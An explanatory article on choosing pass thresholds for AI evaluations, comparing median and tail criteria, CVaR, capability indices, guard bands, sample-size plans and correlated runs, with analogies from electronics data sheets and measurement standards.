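# Pass thresholds for AI evaluations: median and tail criteria

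## What a pass criterion consists of

A pass criterion is the rule that turns an evaluation's measurements into a pass or a fail. A median criterion judges a product by its typical performance, which can mean its middle result or whether it succeeds in at least half of all attempts. A tail criterion judges it by its weaker results, and sets a level that a stated high share of units, tasks or runs must reach. Electronic components illustrate the difference well because their makers usually publish one figure of each kind.

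An operational amplifier is a small chip that strengthens an electrical signal. Texas Instruments' data sheet for one family of these chips, *TLV930x-Q1 40V, 1MHz, RRO Operational Amplifiers for Cost-Sensitive Systems* (2024), lists two values for the current that each amplifier draws when it has nothing to drive: 150 microamperes as the typical value and 175 as the maximum. Chips from one production line differ a little, and their values often follow a bell curve. The typical value is generally the average of that curve, according to the data sheet's chapter *Typical Specifications and Distributions* (2024), so about half of all chips draw more. A buyer who measures every chip in a delivery and returns those that draw more than 150 microamperes will therefore return about half of them, although all of them may be sound, while a limit of 175 microamperes would lead the buyer to return almost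 none.

The exact share depends on what the maker lists as typical. The same amplifier's offset voltage, a small error that would ideally be zero, is ±0.5 millivolts typical and ±2.5 millivolts maximum. Because the average is near zero, Texas Instruments uses the average plus one standard deviation (a measure of scatter) as the typical value and expects 68.2% of chips to fall within it. A buyer with a limit of ±0.5 millivolts would reject about 32% of them. The maximum is five standard deviations from the average, and on an ideal bell curve roughly one chip in 1.7 million would fall beyond it. Real production lines drift, so this figure is rough.

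According to Analog Devices' *Typically Testing “Typical” in a Typical Manner* (2015), chip makers test minimum and maximum values or guarantee them by design, but they do not test typical values, which describe a whole population of chips. Even a maximum is not always an absolute bound. The chip maker Freescale defined the maximum values in one data sheet as the mean plus three standard deviations, a definition that *Freescale v. Too Many Others* praises for its clarity. If the values follow a bell curve, about one part in 740 exceeds that maximum.

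### The requirement and the four parts of the criterion

The buyer who returns half a delivery has measured correctly but mistaken the typical value for the requirement. A requirement states what a product must be like under named conditions, whatever any test finds. Texas Instruments' *LPV521 NanoPower, 1.8V, RRIO, CMOS Input, Operational Amplifier* (2009) lists a supply current of at most 400 nanoamperes at 25 °C and 5 volts (351 is typical), but at most 620 over the range from −40 to 125 °C. For an AI agent, a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps, a requirement might be to succeed in at least 95% of runs on tasks of a named kind, with named tools and one attempt per task.

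A pass criterion tests whether a product meets the requirement. It has four parts: a statistic, a limit, a number of runs and a decision rule.

The statistic is the number that summarizes the measurements. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times each on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 software problems. One agent solved an average of 34.4% of the problems on the first attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% of the problems at least once (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five attempts (pass^5). With a limit of 30%, this agent would pass if the statistic were first-attempt success and fail if it were pass^5, even though the runs are the same.

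The statistic in a pass criterion is usually a mean, a median or another quantile. The mean is the sum of the results divided by their number. The median is the middle result when they are sorted. Quantiles generalize this to other shares of the results, so 5% of results lie below the 5% quantile, and the median is the 50% quantile. Suppose an agent scores 90 out of 100 in seventeen of twenty runs and 10 in the other three. Its mean is 78, its median is 90 and its 10% quantile is 10. If six more runs scored 10 instead of 90, the mean would drop to 54 but the median would still be 90. When a run can only succeed or fail, the median shows only whether more than half of the runs succeeded.

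The limit is the number the evaluator compares the statistic with, and it can differ from the number in the requirement. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), distinguishes the tolerance limit, which bounds the true values, from the acceptance limit, which bounds the measured ones. In one of its examples, the speed limit is 100 km/h and the police radar has a relative uncertainty of 2%, so police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding need a reading of about 107 km/h. The gap between 100 and 107 is a guard band, a margin for measurement uncertainty.

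Benchmarks for AI agents often have a further threshold built into the statistic. *Claw-Eval* (2026) counts the tasks that an agent passed in all three of its runs, where a run passes if it scores at least 0.75. Changing the threshold for a run to 0.70 or 0.80 left the ranking of the models much the same, with a rank correlation of at least 0.89 (1 would mean an identical order). At 0.90 the correlation fell to 0.74.

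The number of runs determines how far the measured statistic can be from its true value. If the requirement is a 95% success rate and an agent is judged on a single run, an agent that succeeds half the time has a 50% chance of passing, and one that exactly meets the requirement has a 5% chance of failing.

The last part of a pass criterion is the decision rule, which sets how to treat this uncertainty. Under the simplest rule, a product passes if its measured value meets the limit. According to OIML, when the measured value is very close to the limit, the chance of a wrong decision is up to 50%, whether the product passes or fails. A stricter rule also requires the confidence bound on the unfavourable side of the measured value to meet the limit. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) compares three rules for approving a manufacturing process, using the same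 statistic and required level for each: a plain threshold, a 95% lower confidence bound and a rule that weighs the costs of the two possible errors. The boundary between approval and refusal is different under each rule.

None of these choices follows from the others, and mathematics alone does not settle them. OIML calls setting both kinds of limit a business or policy decision. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), a paper on the European Union's AI Act, likewise treats the acceptance threshold as a separate choice that remains after a developer has picked a metric and a way to measure it. The Act refers to an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Someone must then decide whether every relevant subgroup of people must clear the threshold, and how much of the uncertainty range must lie above it.

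### Compliant systems and the two errors

A system is compliant if its true performance meets the requirement, regardless of its test result. Similarly, OIML calls an item conforming if the true value of the relevant property lies within the permitted interval, though nobody can observe that value directly. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026), a study of the gates that AI models pass through before release, also treats acceptability as a property of the candidate model, which tests detect only imperfectly. For an agent, one can think of the true value as the success rate it would have over endless runs under the stated conditions.

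A compliant system can fail the test, which is a false rejection, or a non-compliant system can pass it, which is a false acceptance. In quality control, the probability of a false rejection is called the producer's risk, because the producer often cannot sell a good item that was rejected. The probability of a false acceptance is called the consumer's risk, because the consumer relies on an item that is unfit for its purpose.

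A system is compliant if its true value meets the requirement, so the share of compliant systems that fail depends on the requirement as well as the test. The buyer in the earlier example set a limit of 150 microamperes. If the buyer's circuit can supply 175, about half of the compliant chips fail. If it can supply only 150, the returned chips are non-compliant, and the same test on the same delivery rejects no compliant chips except through meter errors. The claim that a test "fails half of all good systems" is therefore incomplete without a definition of a good system.

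The denominator of an error rate also matters. *The Price of Correlated Tests* defines its error rates as the share of unacceptable candidates that pass a given test and the share of acceptable ones that fail it. A customer who sees only the pass mark wants to know what share of the systems that passed are unacceptable. Suppose a test fails 10% of acceptable systems and passes 20% of unacceptable ones. If 90 of 100 candidates are acceptable, 81 of them pass along with 2 unacceptable ones, so about 2% of the pass marks are wrong. If only 10 are acceptable, the same test passes 9 of them along with 18 unacceptable ones, so two thirds of the pass marks are wrong.

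### Four distributions with a middle and a tail

"Median" and "tail" mean little unless the reader knows which set of values they describe. AI evaluations involve at least four such sets, and much confusion comes from mistaking the median of one for the median of another.

One distribution is the spread of a single system's results across runs and tasks. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent based on Anthropic's Sonnet model passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them in all five. The median can make such results look stable. The standard deviation of the agent's score across repeats was 0.007 on the median task, but 0.350 on the quarter of tasks where the score varied.

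Measurement uncertainty is the spread of values that the summary score itself could have taken. Bjarnason and colleagues ran one agent through the whole benchmark ten times and got scores between 28.8% and 32.4%, so with a limit of 30%, the verdict would have depended on which run they kept. This spread is easy to confuse with the variation in the agent's own results because the same randomness contributes to both. More runs will narrow the uncertainty about an agent's average, but they won't make the agent more consistent.

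Another part of a pass criterion is the spread among compliant systems. The typical value on the data sheet describes the middle of that spread for compliant chips. If all the AI agents already on the market met the requirement, a certifier who set the limit at their median score would repeat the buyer's mistake and fail about half of them.

The people used for comparison also vary in performance. If an AI system for reading X-rays must match the median radiologist in a comparison group, about half of the radiologists in that group would fall below the threshold.

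A single criterion can draw on several of these distributions. For example, "The agent's median run must beat nine out of ten human experts, with 95% confidence" uses the median of the agent's runs, a tail of the human experts' scores and a tail of the measurement uncertainty, so calling it a median criterion describes only part of it.

### Passing by a high score and passing by a low one

The poor end of a distribution can be the low end or the high end, depending on what is measured. The data sheet for the TLV930x-Q1 amplifiers lists a minimum for the gain (120 decibels, against 130 typical) and a maximum for the current, because a designer wants high gain and low current. AI evaluations also use both minimums and maximums, sometimes within one rule. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) sets conditions for deploying a classifier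 meant to identify rescue zones and feed a navigation display underground. The 5% quantile of its performance over repeated runs must exceed a chosen multiple of chance. The 95% quantile of one of its error rates, the share of predictions that name a class no longer present at the site, must stay below 0.279, half of what guessing would produce. Only the error limit includes a guard band; the performance condition compares the estimated quantile directly with the threshold.

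When a capability is required, a tail criterion looks at the worst runs, because passing means scoring high. When a dangerous capability must be absent, passing means scoring low, so the criterion looks at the best runs. The coding agent that solved 34.4% of problems at the first attempt solved 15.5% in all five attempts and 52.9% in at least one. An employer who wants the same repair to work every time should look at the 15.5% figure. If the problems were steps in a cyberattack, the relevant figure would be 52.9%, because an attacker who fails can usually try again. The average would overstate the agent's reliability in the first case and understate its potential danger in the second.

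A false acceptance then means concluding that a capability is absent when the system has it. The margin for uncertainty must also move below the level of capability that would be unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that frontier AI companies rely on capability thresholds to judge whether a risk is acceptable, often without the safety margins that regulatory documents require.

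## Judging a system by its typical results or by its poor results

Even when an evaluator has run two systems enough times to rule out luck in their scores, the choice between a median and a tail criterion can decide which system passes.

Say the limit is 70 points and both systems' scores follow a bell curve. System A has a median of 80 and a standard deviation of 5. System B has a median of 85 and a standard deviation of 15. Both pass on the median, and B looks better by five points. A tail criterion might instead require the 5% quantile to reach 70, so that at least 95% of runs score 70 or more. A's 5% quantile is 71.8 and B's is 60.3, so A passes and B fails. A scores below 70 in about 2% of its runs, and B in about 16%.

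Which system is better depends on how it will be used. A company that lets the system answer customers unsupervised should prefer A, because every poor answer reaches a customer. A designer who generates three drafts and keeps the best one should prefer B, because the best of three independent runs averages about 98 for B and 84 for A.

### Converting one criterion into the other

On a bell curve, a low quantile equals the median minus z standard deviations, where z is 1.28 for the worst 10% of runs, 1.645 for the worst 5% and 2.33 for the worst 1%. A tail criterion with a limit of 70 is therefore the same as a median criterion with a limit of 70 plus z standard deviations. At the 5% level, A needs a median of 78.2 and B needs one of 94.7. The equivalent median limit depends on a system's spread, so no single limit works for both. Whether a system passes also depends on the chosen share of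 runs. A's 1% quantile is 68.4, so A would fail a criterion that required 70 in 99% of runs.

The conversion is unreliable when the scores are skewed. *Iteration Without Elaboration* (2026) compares systems that translate questions into database queries. One system, DSR-SQL, had a median response time of 38.8 seconds over 934 queries, but its slowest query took 546.6 seconds. The standard deviation was about 29 seconds, and that one query accounts for nearly a third of the variance. The formula puts the 5% quantile at minus 9 seconds, although the fastest query took 19.2 seconds. The paper reports the median as the representative figure because it attributes the long delays to the outside service that all the systems used. That is reasonable for comparing the systems, but the delays still affect a user who needs an answer within a minute, whatever their cause.

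Scores can also have two peaks. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) had agents collect trade records from a simulated service that returned errors and duplicates. On one task, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored either 0 or 1. In 30 further runs, it solved the task 14 times and failed 16 times, so no run scored close to the average. The result depended on whether GPT-4o changed a page request that was off by one. The median outcome was a failure, but it would have been a success if two of the failed runs had succeeded.

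On a benchmark with a maximum score of 100, B's scores could not follow the bell curve assumed above, because about 16% of its runs would have to score more than 100.

An average and a standard deviation guarantee much less if the results may not follow a bell curve. For any distribution with a single peak, fewer than 5% of values lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. An evaluator who knew only that A's results had a single peak, along with their average and standard deviation, could be sure that the 5% quantile was at least 65, which is too low to guarantee a pass. Reading the quantile directly from the results is safer, but it takes many runs.

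### Combining the average and the spread in one index

Manufacturers often judge a production process by its capability index, Cpk, which takes account of both the average and the spread. NIST's *What is Process Capability?*, a handbook page from the US standards institute, defines it as the distance from the mean to the nearer limit, divided by three standard deviations. With only a lower limit, the formula is:

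index = (mean − limit) / (3 × standard deviation)

A's index is 10/15, or 0.67, and B's is 15/45, or 0.33. Factories typically require 1.00, 1.33 or 1.67, according to *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples*, so neither system would be approved. If results follow a bell curve, requiring a minimum index is equivalent to setting a tail criterion. An index of 0.55 corresponds to the 5% criterion that A passed, and an index of 1.00 allows about one result in 740 to fall below the limit.

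For data that do not follow a bell curve, NIST lists versions based on the median and extreme percentiles. One divides the distance from the median to the lower limit by the distance from the median to the 0.5% quantile. This ratio reaches 1 exactly when 99.5% of results meet the limit.

Albertini, Araújo and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, adapt the index to AI systems. Their method has four steps:

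1. The developer and the people with a stake in the system agree on a minimum or maximum for a performance figure, such as the share of frauds it detects.
2. The developer draws a test sample in which each kind of case appears in its real proportion.
3. The developer resamples the test results 1,000 times (a technique called bootstrapping) to obtain a 95% confidence interval for the performance figure.
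4. The developer divides the distance from the mean to the limit by the distance from the mean to the confidence bound on the same side. The paper treats an index below 1 as unacceptable and one above 2 as excellent.

The paper applies this to two systems already in use. One estimates the free deck space on offshore oil platforms from photographs. Its estimate had to fall within an expert's range for at least 70% of images, and it did for 35 of 42, or 83%. The confidence interval ran from 71.4% to 92.9%, which gives an index of 1.12. The paper prints the fraction for the index upside down, but its result is right. The researchers concluded that the system could be considered for deployment, with continued monitoring.

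The other system detects credit card fraud and had to catch at least 98% of frauds. It caught 8,951 of 9,033, or 99.1%, and received an index of 1.98. That index is based on an interval of 98.55% to 99.67%, which seems too wide for so many cases. The usual formula for a proportion gives roughly 98.9% to 99.3%, which would raise the index above 5.

Four practitioners, two of whom had supplied the cases, found the method suitable. One of them doubted that the index adds much when the average is far from the limit. The researchers call their evidence preliminary.

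A larger problem is that the fourth step divides by the uncertainty about the average result, whereas the factory index divides by the spread of individual results. The resulting index reaches 1 exactly when the confidence bound reaches the limit, so it is a confidence-bound rule for the average and no longer a tail criterion. It also rises with the size of the test. If the deck system had been equally accurate on 168 images, its index would have been about 2.2, or "excellent", even though it still misjudged one image in six. After 100 runs, system B would have an index of about 5, although 16% of its runs score below 70.

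### When a run can only succeed or fail

Many AI evaluations record only whether each run succeeded. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) models such a run as a random draw with a fixed probability of success for each task. A median criterion then requires only that at least half of runs succeed. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the 5% quantile is 1 when fewer than 5% of runs fail, so the tail criterion requires a 95% success rate.

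When each run is recorded only as a success or a failure, both criteria set a minimum success rate, which is 50% for the median criterion and 95% for the tail criterion. The standard deviation adds no information because it is the square root of p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. If a score of 70 counts as a success, system A succeeds in 97.7% of its runs and meets both criteria, while system B succeeds in 84.1% and meets only the median criterion. However, the evaluator can no longer tell whether a failed run scored 69 or 20.

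A required rate of 95% also doesn't specify how failures are distributed across tasks. One agent might succeed 95% of the time on every task, while another might always succeed on 95% of the tasks and never on the rest. Both average 95%, but the first would succeed in all of five attempts on 77% of tasks (its pass^5), and the second on 95%. Retrying a failed task would usually work for the first agent but never for the second. The requirement should state whether 95% is the success rate required on each task or the share of tasks the agent must solve reliably.

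### What each statistic leaves out

A quantile can show the score at which the worst 5% of runs begin, but not how bad those runs are. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at the 5% level measures this by averaging the scores of the worst 5% of runs. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes the mean, the quantile and CVaR as weighted averages of quantiles. The mean weights all quantiles equally, a single quantile corresponds to putting all the weight on one, and CVaR spreads the weight evenly over the worst ones.

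The table adds a system C, which is identical to A except that its worst 4% of runs score 0.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 80 | 85 | 77.2 |
| Median | 80 | 85 | 80 |
| 5% quantile | 71.8 | 60.3 | 71.8 |
| Average of the worst 5% (CVaR) | 69.7 | 54.1 | 14.3 |

C's complete failures leave the median and the 5% quantile unchanged and lower the mean by less than three points, but they lower CVaR from 69.7 to 14.3. CVaR is also the strictest of the four statistics for a given limit. A passes on its 5% quantile but narrowly misses 70 on the average of its worst 5%. No system can pass on CVaR and fail the same limit on the quantile. Rockafellar and Uryasev point out in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* that a portfolio with a low CVaR necessarily has a low value at risk, the finance term for a quantile of the losses. The Basel Committee (2016), which sets standards for bank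 regulation, replaced value at risk with CVaR in its market risk rules, under the name "expected shortfall", to capture the tail better.

Every failure affects the mean, but good runs can offset bad ones. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores, as a more robust summary. The interquartile mean suits comparisons of typical performance, but it doesn't work as a tail criterion because it is the same for A and C.

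The mean can reflect failures better than the median. In *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026), one prompt style had the highest mean speed score over two tasks, but its median tied for third on one task and for second on the other. It was one of two styles that never scored zero. On one of the tasks, though, the differences between styles were well within the variation from run to run.

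Two tail criteria can also give opposite results. In the trade-records test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5 and Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost the same mean score, 0.930 and 0.924. GPT-5 reached 0.9 in 72% of its runs and Haiku in 60%. But the worst fifth of runs averaged 0.720 for GPT-5 and 0.799 for Haiku, and GPT-5 scored 0 at least once while Haiku never scored below 0.787. Only GPT-5 would pass if the requirement were 0.9 in at least 70% of runs, but only Haiku would pass if the worst fifth had to average at least 0.75.

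How often CVaR changes a verdict depends on the systems being judged. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) used three language models to rate the harm in eleven models' answers to 901 socially sensitive prompts. Higher scores mean more harm, so CVaR is the average of the highest 5%. The paper stresses how much the mean conceals and proposes admitting only models whose CVaR stays below a set tolerance. Yet its rankings by mean and by CVaR differ only in the order of two adjacent models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a slightly lower mean than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.449 against 0.463) but a higher CVaR (3.78 against 3.50).

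CVaR can rank models differently depending on the scale used, because it is an average and so depends on the distances between scores as well as their order. For the same data, Abhishek and colleagues calculate it on both a harm score between 0 and 1 and a logarithmic version of that score. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a lower CVaR than Qwen3 on the logarithmic scale but a higher one on the original scale, although both scales rank every answer identically. A quantile criterion avoids this problem, because changing the scale changes the quantile and the limit together.

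For pass/fail results, CVaR adds little to the success rate. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) shows that when results below the maximum are rarer than the chosen tail share, the mean completely determines CVaR. If 2% of runs fail, the worst 5% contains two failures for every three successes and averages 0.6, which the evaluator could have calculated from the success rate.

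### Limits set within a field of compliant systems

An evaluator can also set the limit from the spread of scores among compliant systems. Suppose users need a score of at least 65, and the scores of systems that meet this requirement are approximately normally distributed, with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 5. A limit at their median, 80, fails 50% of them. A limit of 75 fails 16%, and one at their 5% quantile, 71.8, fails 5%. These are all false rejections, and more runs would not prevent them because the scores are already exact.

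Lowering the limit from 80 to 71.8 lets another 45% of the field pass. These systems are weaker than the ones that passed before, but they all meet the requirement. If true scores are known, even a limit of 65 would admit every system that users could use and none that they should refuse. A stricter limit prevents false acceptances only when measurements are uncertain.

The objection is stronger if 65 was too low, for instance because systems that score 68 harm their users. The evaluator should then raise the requirement and justify the new figure by what happens in use, not by the other entrants' scores. If the field's mean score rose to 90, a limit at its 5% quantile would rise to 81.8 and exclude a system that scored 80, even if it did the job as well as before. If the mean were 60, the limit would fall to 51.8 and unsuitable systems would pass. Grading candidates against reference models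 carries the same risk when the reference models change.

Sometimes nobody can say what score a task requires. One practitioner whom Albertini and colleagues interviewed raised this doubt about problems too abstract for a clear threshold. Comparison with other systems may then be the only guide available, and a buyer who can take only the three best systems has to compare them anyway. In both cases, a pass shows how a system ranks among its competitors, but not whether it is good enough for the task.

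## Deciding from a limited number of runs

The scores and success rates compared so far were true values, but an evaluator has to decide from a few dozen or a few hundred runs. Suppose an agent must succeed in at least 95% of its runs, and it succeeds in 57 out of 59, or 96.6%. An agent with a true success rate of only 93% would do at least that well in about one in five sets of 59 runs, so the result leaves doubt about whether the agent meets the requirement.

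An operating characteristic curve shows the effect of this doubt by plotting the probability of passing a test against the system's true performance. *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk* describes the factory version, in which the horizontal axis typically gives the percentage of defective items in a delivery and the vertical axis gives the probability that the buyer accepts it. A perfect test would have a step-shaped curve, at zero for every non-compliant system and at one for every compliant system. A real test's curve slopes between zero and one. Below the requirement, the height of the curve is the probability of a false acceptance, and above it, the gap between the curve and one is the probability of a false rejection. More runs make the slope steeper. A stricter limit shifts the curve, making false acceptances rarer and false rejections more common.

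### Why 59 runs

Suppose the evaluator passes an agent only if every run succeeds. If the runs are independent, an agent with a success rate of p succeeds in all n runs with probability pⁿ. At a success rate of 95%, that probability is 5.1% for 58 runs and 4.8% for 59. Agents below 95% pass even less often. So the evaluator needs at least 59 runs to keep the probability of a false acceptance below 5% for every non-compliant agent.

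Engineers call this a 95/95 plan. The first number is the share of runs that must succeed, and the second is the confidence. An evaluator can choose them separately. For example, 95% success with 99% confidence requires 90 runs with no failures, while 99% success with 95% confidence requires 299. A confidence of 95% limits a non-compliant agent's chance of passing to 5%, but it does not limit the share of passing agents that are non-compliant.

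Nuclear engineers use the same arithmetic, which they call Wilks' formula, for results that are quantities. They simulate a reactor accident 59 times with varied inputs and take the highest temperature. They can then be 95% confident that at least 95% of all possible simulations would stay below it. Porter, in *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools*, attributes the method's popularity to its simplicity and its fit with established regulation.

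The method errs on the safe side, often by a wide margin. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), of Idaho National Laboratory, tested it on a bell curve whose true 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. With 59 runs, the method put it at 2.313, which is 41% too high and close to the 99th percentile. Using the second-highest of 93 results lowered the estimate to 2.115, and using the third-highest of 124 lowered it to 2.034. The estimate also changes from one set of runs to the next, and the highest of 59 new results will exceed the highest of the first 59 half the time. Pal and Makai, in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, object that an analyst who repeats the search has a considerable chance of finding a higher value. They propose a sign test instead, which counts how many results fall on the acceptable side of a fixed limit, much as an AI evaluator counts successful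 runs.

### How often compliant agents fail

Under the simplest decision rule, called a point-estimate rule, an agent can fail two of 59 runs and still reach a limit of 95%, but a third failure would lower its success rate to 94.9%.

A confidence-bound rule also requires the lower confidence bound to reach 95%. If an agent succeeds in all of its 59 runs, the exact 95% lower bound is 95.05%, so it passes. If it fails one of the 59, its measured rate is still 98.3%, but the bound drops to 92.2% and it does not pass.

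The table gives the probability that an agent fails under each rule. The last two columns apply the confidence-bound rule to longer tests, which can allow one or two failures at the same confidence.

| True success rate | 59 runs, up to 2 failures (point estimate) | 59 runs, no failures (95% bound) | 93 runs, up to 1 failure (95% bound) | 124 runs, up to 2 failures (95% bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
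| 90% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 95% | 57% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 97% | 26% | 83% | 77% | 72% |
| 99% | 2% | 45% | 24% | 13% |
| 99.9% | under 0.1% | 6% | 0.4% | under 0.1% |

An agent at exactly 95% is compliant, but it fails 57% of the time under the point-estimate rule and 95% of the time under the confidence-bound rule. No practical number of runs can distinguish an agent at 95.0% from one at 94.9%, so a rule designed to fail the second agent 95% of the time must fail the first almost as often.

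Under the point-estimate rule, an agent whose true success rate is exactly the required 95% has a roughly even chance of failing the test. The chance is not exactly half because the number of failed runs has to be whole. With 60 runs, an agent with three failures has a measured rate of exactly 95% and passes, so the chance of failing the test is only 35%. With 1,000 runs, it is about 46%. A single extra run can make the test noticeably easier at the same threshold, because it can raise the number of failures allowed.

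The point-estimate rule makes passing easier for good agents, but also for slightly deficient ones. An agent with a true success rate of 93% passes 21% of the time under that rule, against 1.4% when no failures are allowed. But the stricter rule has a 45% chance of rejecting an agent with a true rate of 99%, which fails only one-fifth as often as the requirement permits. To have an even chance of passing the 59-run test, an agent needs a true success rate of 98.8%. To pass 95% of the time, it needs 99.91%, or about one failure in 1,150 runs, a higher success rate than a developer who read only "at least 95%" would expect.

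Longer tests can reduce false rejections without weakening the protection against false acceptance. At a true rate of 99%, the share of false rejections drops from 45% with 59 runs to 24% with 93 and 13% with 124. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes such a test by two numbers, the sample size and the largest number of defects the buyer will tolerate. A planner can choose both by fixing two points on the operating characteristic curve, one for a quality that should nearly always pass and one for a quality that should nearly always fail. If agents at 99% should pass at least 95% of the time and agents at 95% should fail at least 95% of the time, the shortest plan allows up to four failures in 181 runs. It fails 3.6% of agents at 99% and takes about three times as many runs as the 59-run plan.

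The evaluator has to pick the plan before the first run. Someone who plans 59 runs, sees one failure and then carries on to 93 gives the agent a second chance, which raises the probability of passing an agent that succeeds on exactly 95% of runs from 4.8% to 7.5%.

### Guard bands and who bears the doubt

A confidence-bound rule has the same effect as tightening the limit. To pass a requirement of 95%, an agent needs a measured success rate of 100% in 59 runs, 98.9% in 93 runs, 98.4% in 124 runs and 96.2% in 1,000 runs. The gap between the measured rate needed and 95% is called a guard band, and it shrinks with more runs.

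Measurement specialists distinguish three ways to place the limit. Under simple acceptance, the limit equals the requirement, with no guard band. The point-estimate rule is an example. OIML also calls this "shared risk", because producer and user share the consequences of wrong decisions. The two parties usually also agree on a maximum measurement uncertainty. For instance, inspectors of measuring instruments have used simple acceptance on condition that the uncertainty is at most a third of the permitted error. The equivalent for an AI evaluation would be a minimum number of runs.

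Under guarded acceptance, the limit is stricter than the requirement, so a product passes only if there is good evidence that it complies. An uncertain result therefore counts against the producer. Guarded rejection sets the limit looser than the requirement, so a product fails only if there is good evidence that it does not comply. This protects the producer, but the user bears the risk that a product that passed does not comply. The police who waited for a radar reading of 107 km/h were applying guarded rejection. OIML's other example concerns nandrolone, a banned growth promoter that also occurs naturally in some animals and has a threshold of 2.00 micrograms per litre. A laboratory whose measurements of ten prepared samples had a standard deviation of 0.20 adds a guard band of 0.37 and treats a sample as suspect only if it measures 2.37 or more.

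The 59-run test can use any of the three rules. Under guarded rejection at 95% confidence, an agent fails the test only if it fails seven or more runs. An agent with a true success rate of exactly 95% fails the test less than 3% of the time, but an agent with a true rate of 90% passes 62% of the time. The 90% agent would pass 6% of the time under simple acceptance and 0.2% of the time under guarded acceptance.

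ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the international association of bodies that accredit laboratories, lists common sizes for guard bands. They are multiples of the expanded uncertainty, which is usually twice the standard deviation of the measurement. If measurement errors follow a bell curve, the probability that an accepted item is non-compliant is:

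- up to 50% with no guard band
- below 5% with 0.83 times the expanded uncertainty
- below 2.5% with 1 times
- below 0.16% with 1.5 times.

These are worst cases, for an item whose measured value is exactly at the limit. The average risk over all items can be far lower if few of them are near the limit. ILAC warns that the risk for an individual item can be almost 50% even when the average risk is 2%. Even the default size of the guard band is a convention. When OIML described ISO 14253-1, an industrial standard for machined parts, in 2012, the standard set the guard band at the full expanded uncertainty. The 2017 edition in ILAC's list sets it at 0.83 times that uncertainty, which makes it easier for producers' parts to pass.

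A guard band that depends on the uncertainty also makes the same product more likely to fail in a laboratory with poor instruments. Some regulators avoid this by fixing one guard band for everyone. The World Anti-Doping Agency calculates its guard band from the largest uncertainty it permits, whatever an individual laboratory achieves. AI evaluators would face the same problem if one tested an agent 59 times and another tested it 1,000 times. An agent with a 99% success rate would fail almost half the time with the first and practically never with the second.

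A test can have more than two outcomes. ILAC describes a four-way result in which a product that meets the requirement but lies within the guard band gets a "conditional pass", and one that misses the requirement by less than the guard band gets a "conditional fail". An agent with 58 successes in 59 runs would get a conditional pass, which gives the customer much more information than a fail would.

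ILAC leaves the choice of decision rule, and therefore the risk, with the customer. The standard for testing laboratories, ISO/IEC 17025, requires the laboratory to agree the rule with the customer unless the specification already contains one. ILAC expects this agreement before any measurements, since the same result can pass with one guard band and fail with a larger one. It adds that customers often think only of false acceptances at first, although a false rejection can lead to an expensive recall. The right size for the guard band therefore depends on the consequences of each error.

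### Repeated runs on the same tasks

All of these figures assume independent runs, but agent evaluations often break that assumption by running an agent several times on each task. Suppose an evaluator draws 12 tasks at random and runs each one five times. If the agent, as before, always succeeds on 95% of tasks and never on the rest, every repeat gives the same result as the first run, so the 60 runs are only as informative as 12. The agent has a 54% chance of finishing without a failure, compared with 5% if all 60 runs were independent. The repeats would be useful if the requirement concerned how reliably the agent does one particular task.

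Most agents lie between these extremes. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how much of the variation in results comes from differences between tasks. It is 0 if every task is equally hard for the agent and 1 if the agent either always or never solves each task. With m runs per task, the variance of the average grows by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

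For 100 tasks with five runs each and a within-task correlation of 0.6, the design effect is 3.4, so the 500 runs are equivalent to about 147 independent ones. Doubling the runs to ten per task would raise that number only to 156, and further repetition could not raise it above 167. Running 500 different tasks once each would give 500 independent runs.

Real agent data can be worse than this example. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) analysed seven collections of agent runs, in most of which several agents or several attempts covered the same tasks. The correlation was between 0.25 and 0.81 in six collections and zero in the other, which was tiny. In one collection, 520 terminal sessions on only 13 tasks gave about as much information as 30 independent runs. In another, 899 attempts at code repair on 382 tasks gave as much information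 as 459 independent runs.

Gan and colleagues studied how many of these runs an automatic judge could grade without a human. They first used a standard certificate, which assumes that runs are independent and guarantees with 95% confidence that the judge's error rate stays within a chosen budget. For a collection of web tasks and a budget of 20%, the certificate allowed the judge to grade 98% of the runs. But when the researchers repeatedly redrew the 32 tasks, the error rate exceeded the budget in 17.5% of the draws, rather than at most 5%. The evidence for this failure is limited because it comes from one strongly clustered collection, and the guarantee held in simulations that imitated it.

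Tasks can also resemble each other without being identical. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports results on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that produces many variants of a school mathematics problem from one template. A small language model answered 100 problems at a time. When the problems came from 100 different templates, the model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across selections of problems. With ten variants from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The usual 95% confidence intervals were about equally wide in both cases, but with ten templates they contained the model's true score only 51% of the time. Under a point-estimate rule, a model whose true score is ten points above the pass threshold would fail the ten-template test about 14% of the time and the 100-template test almost never.

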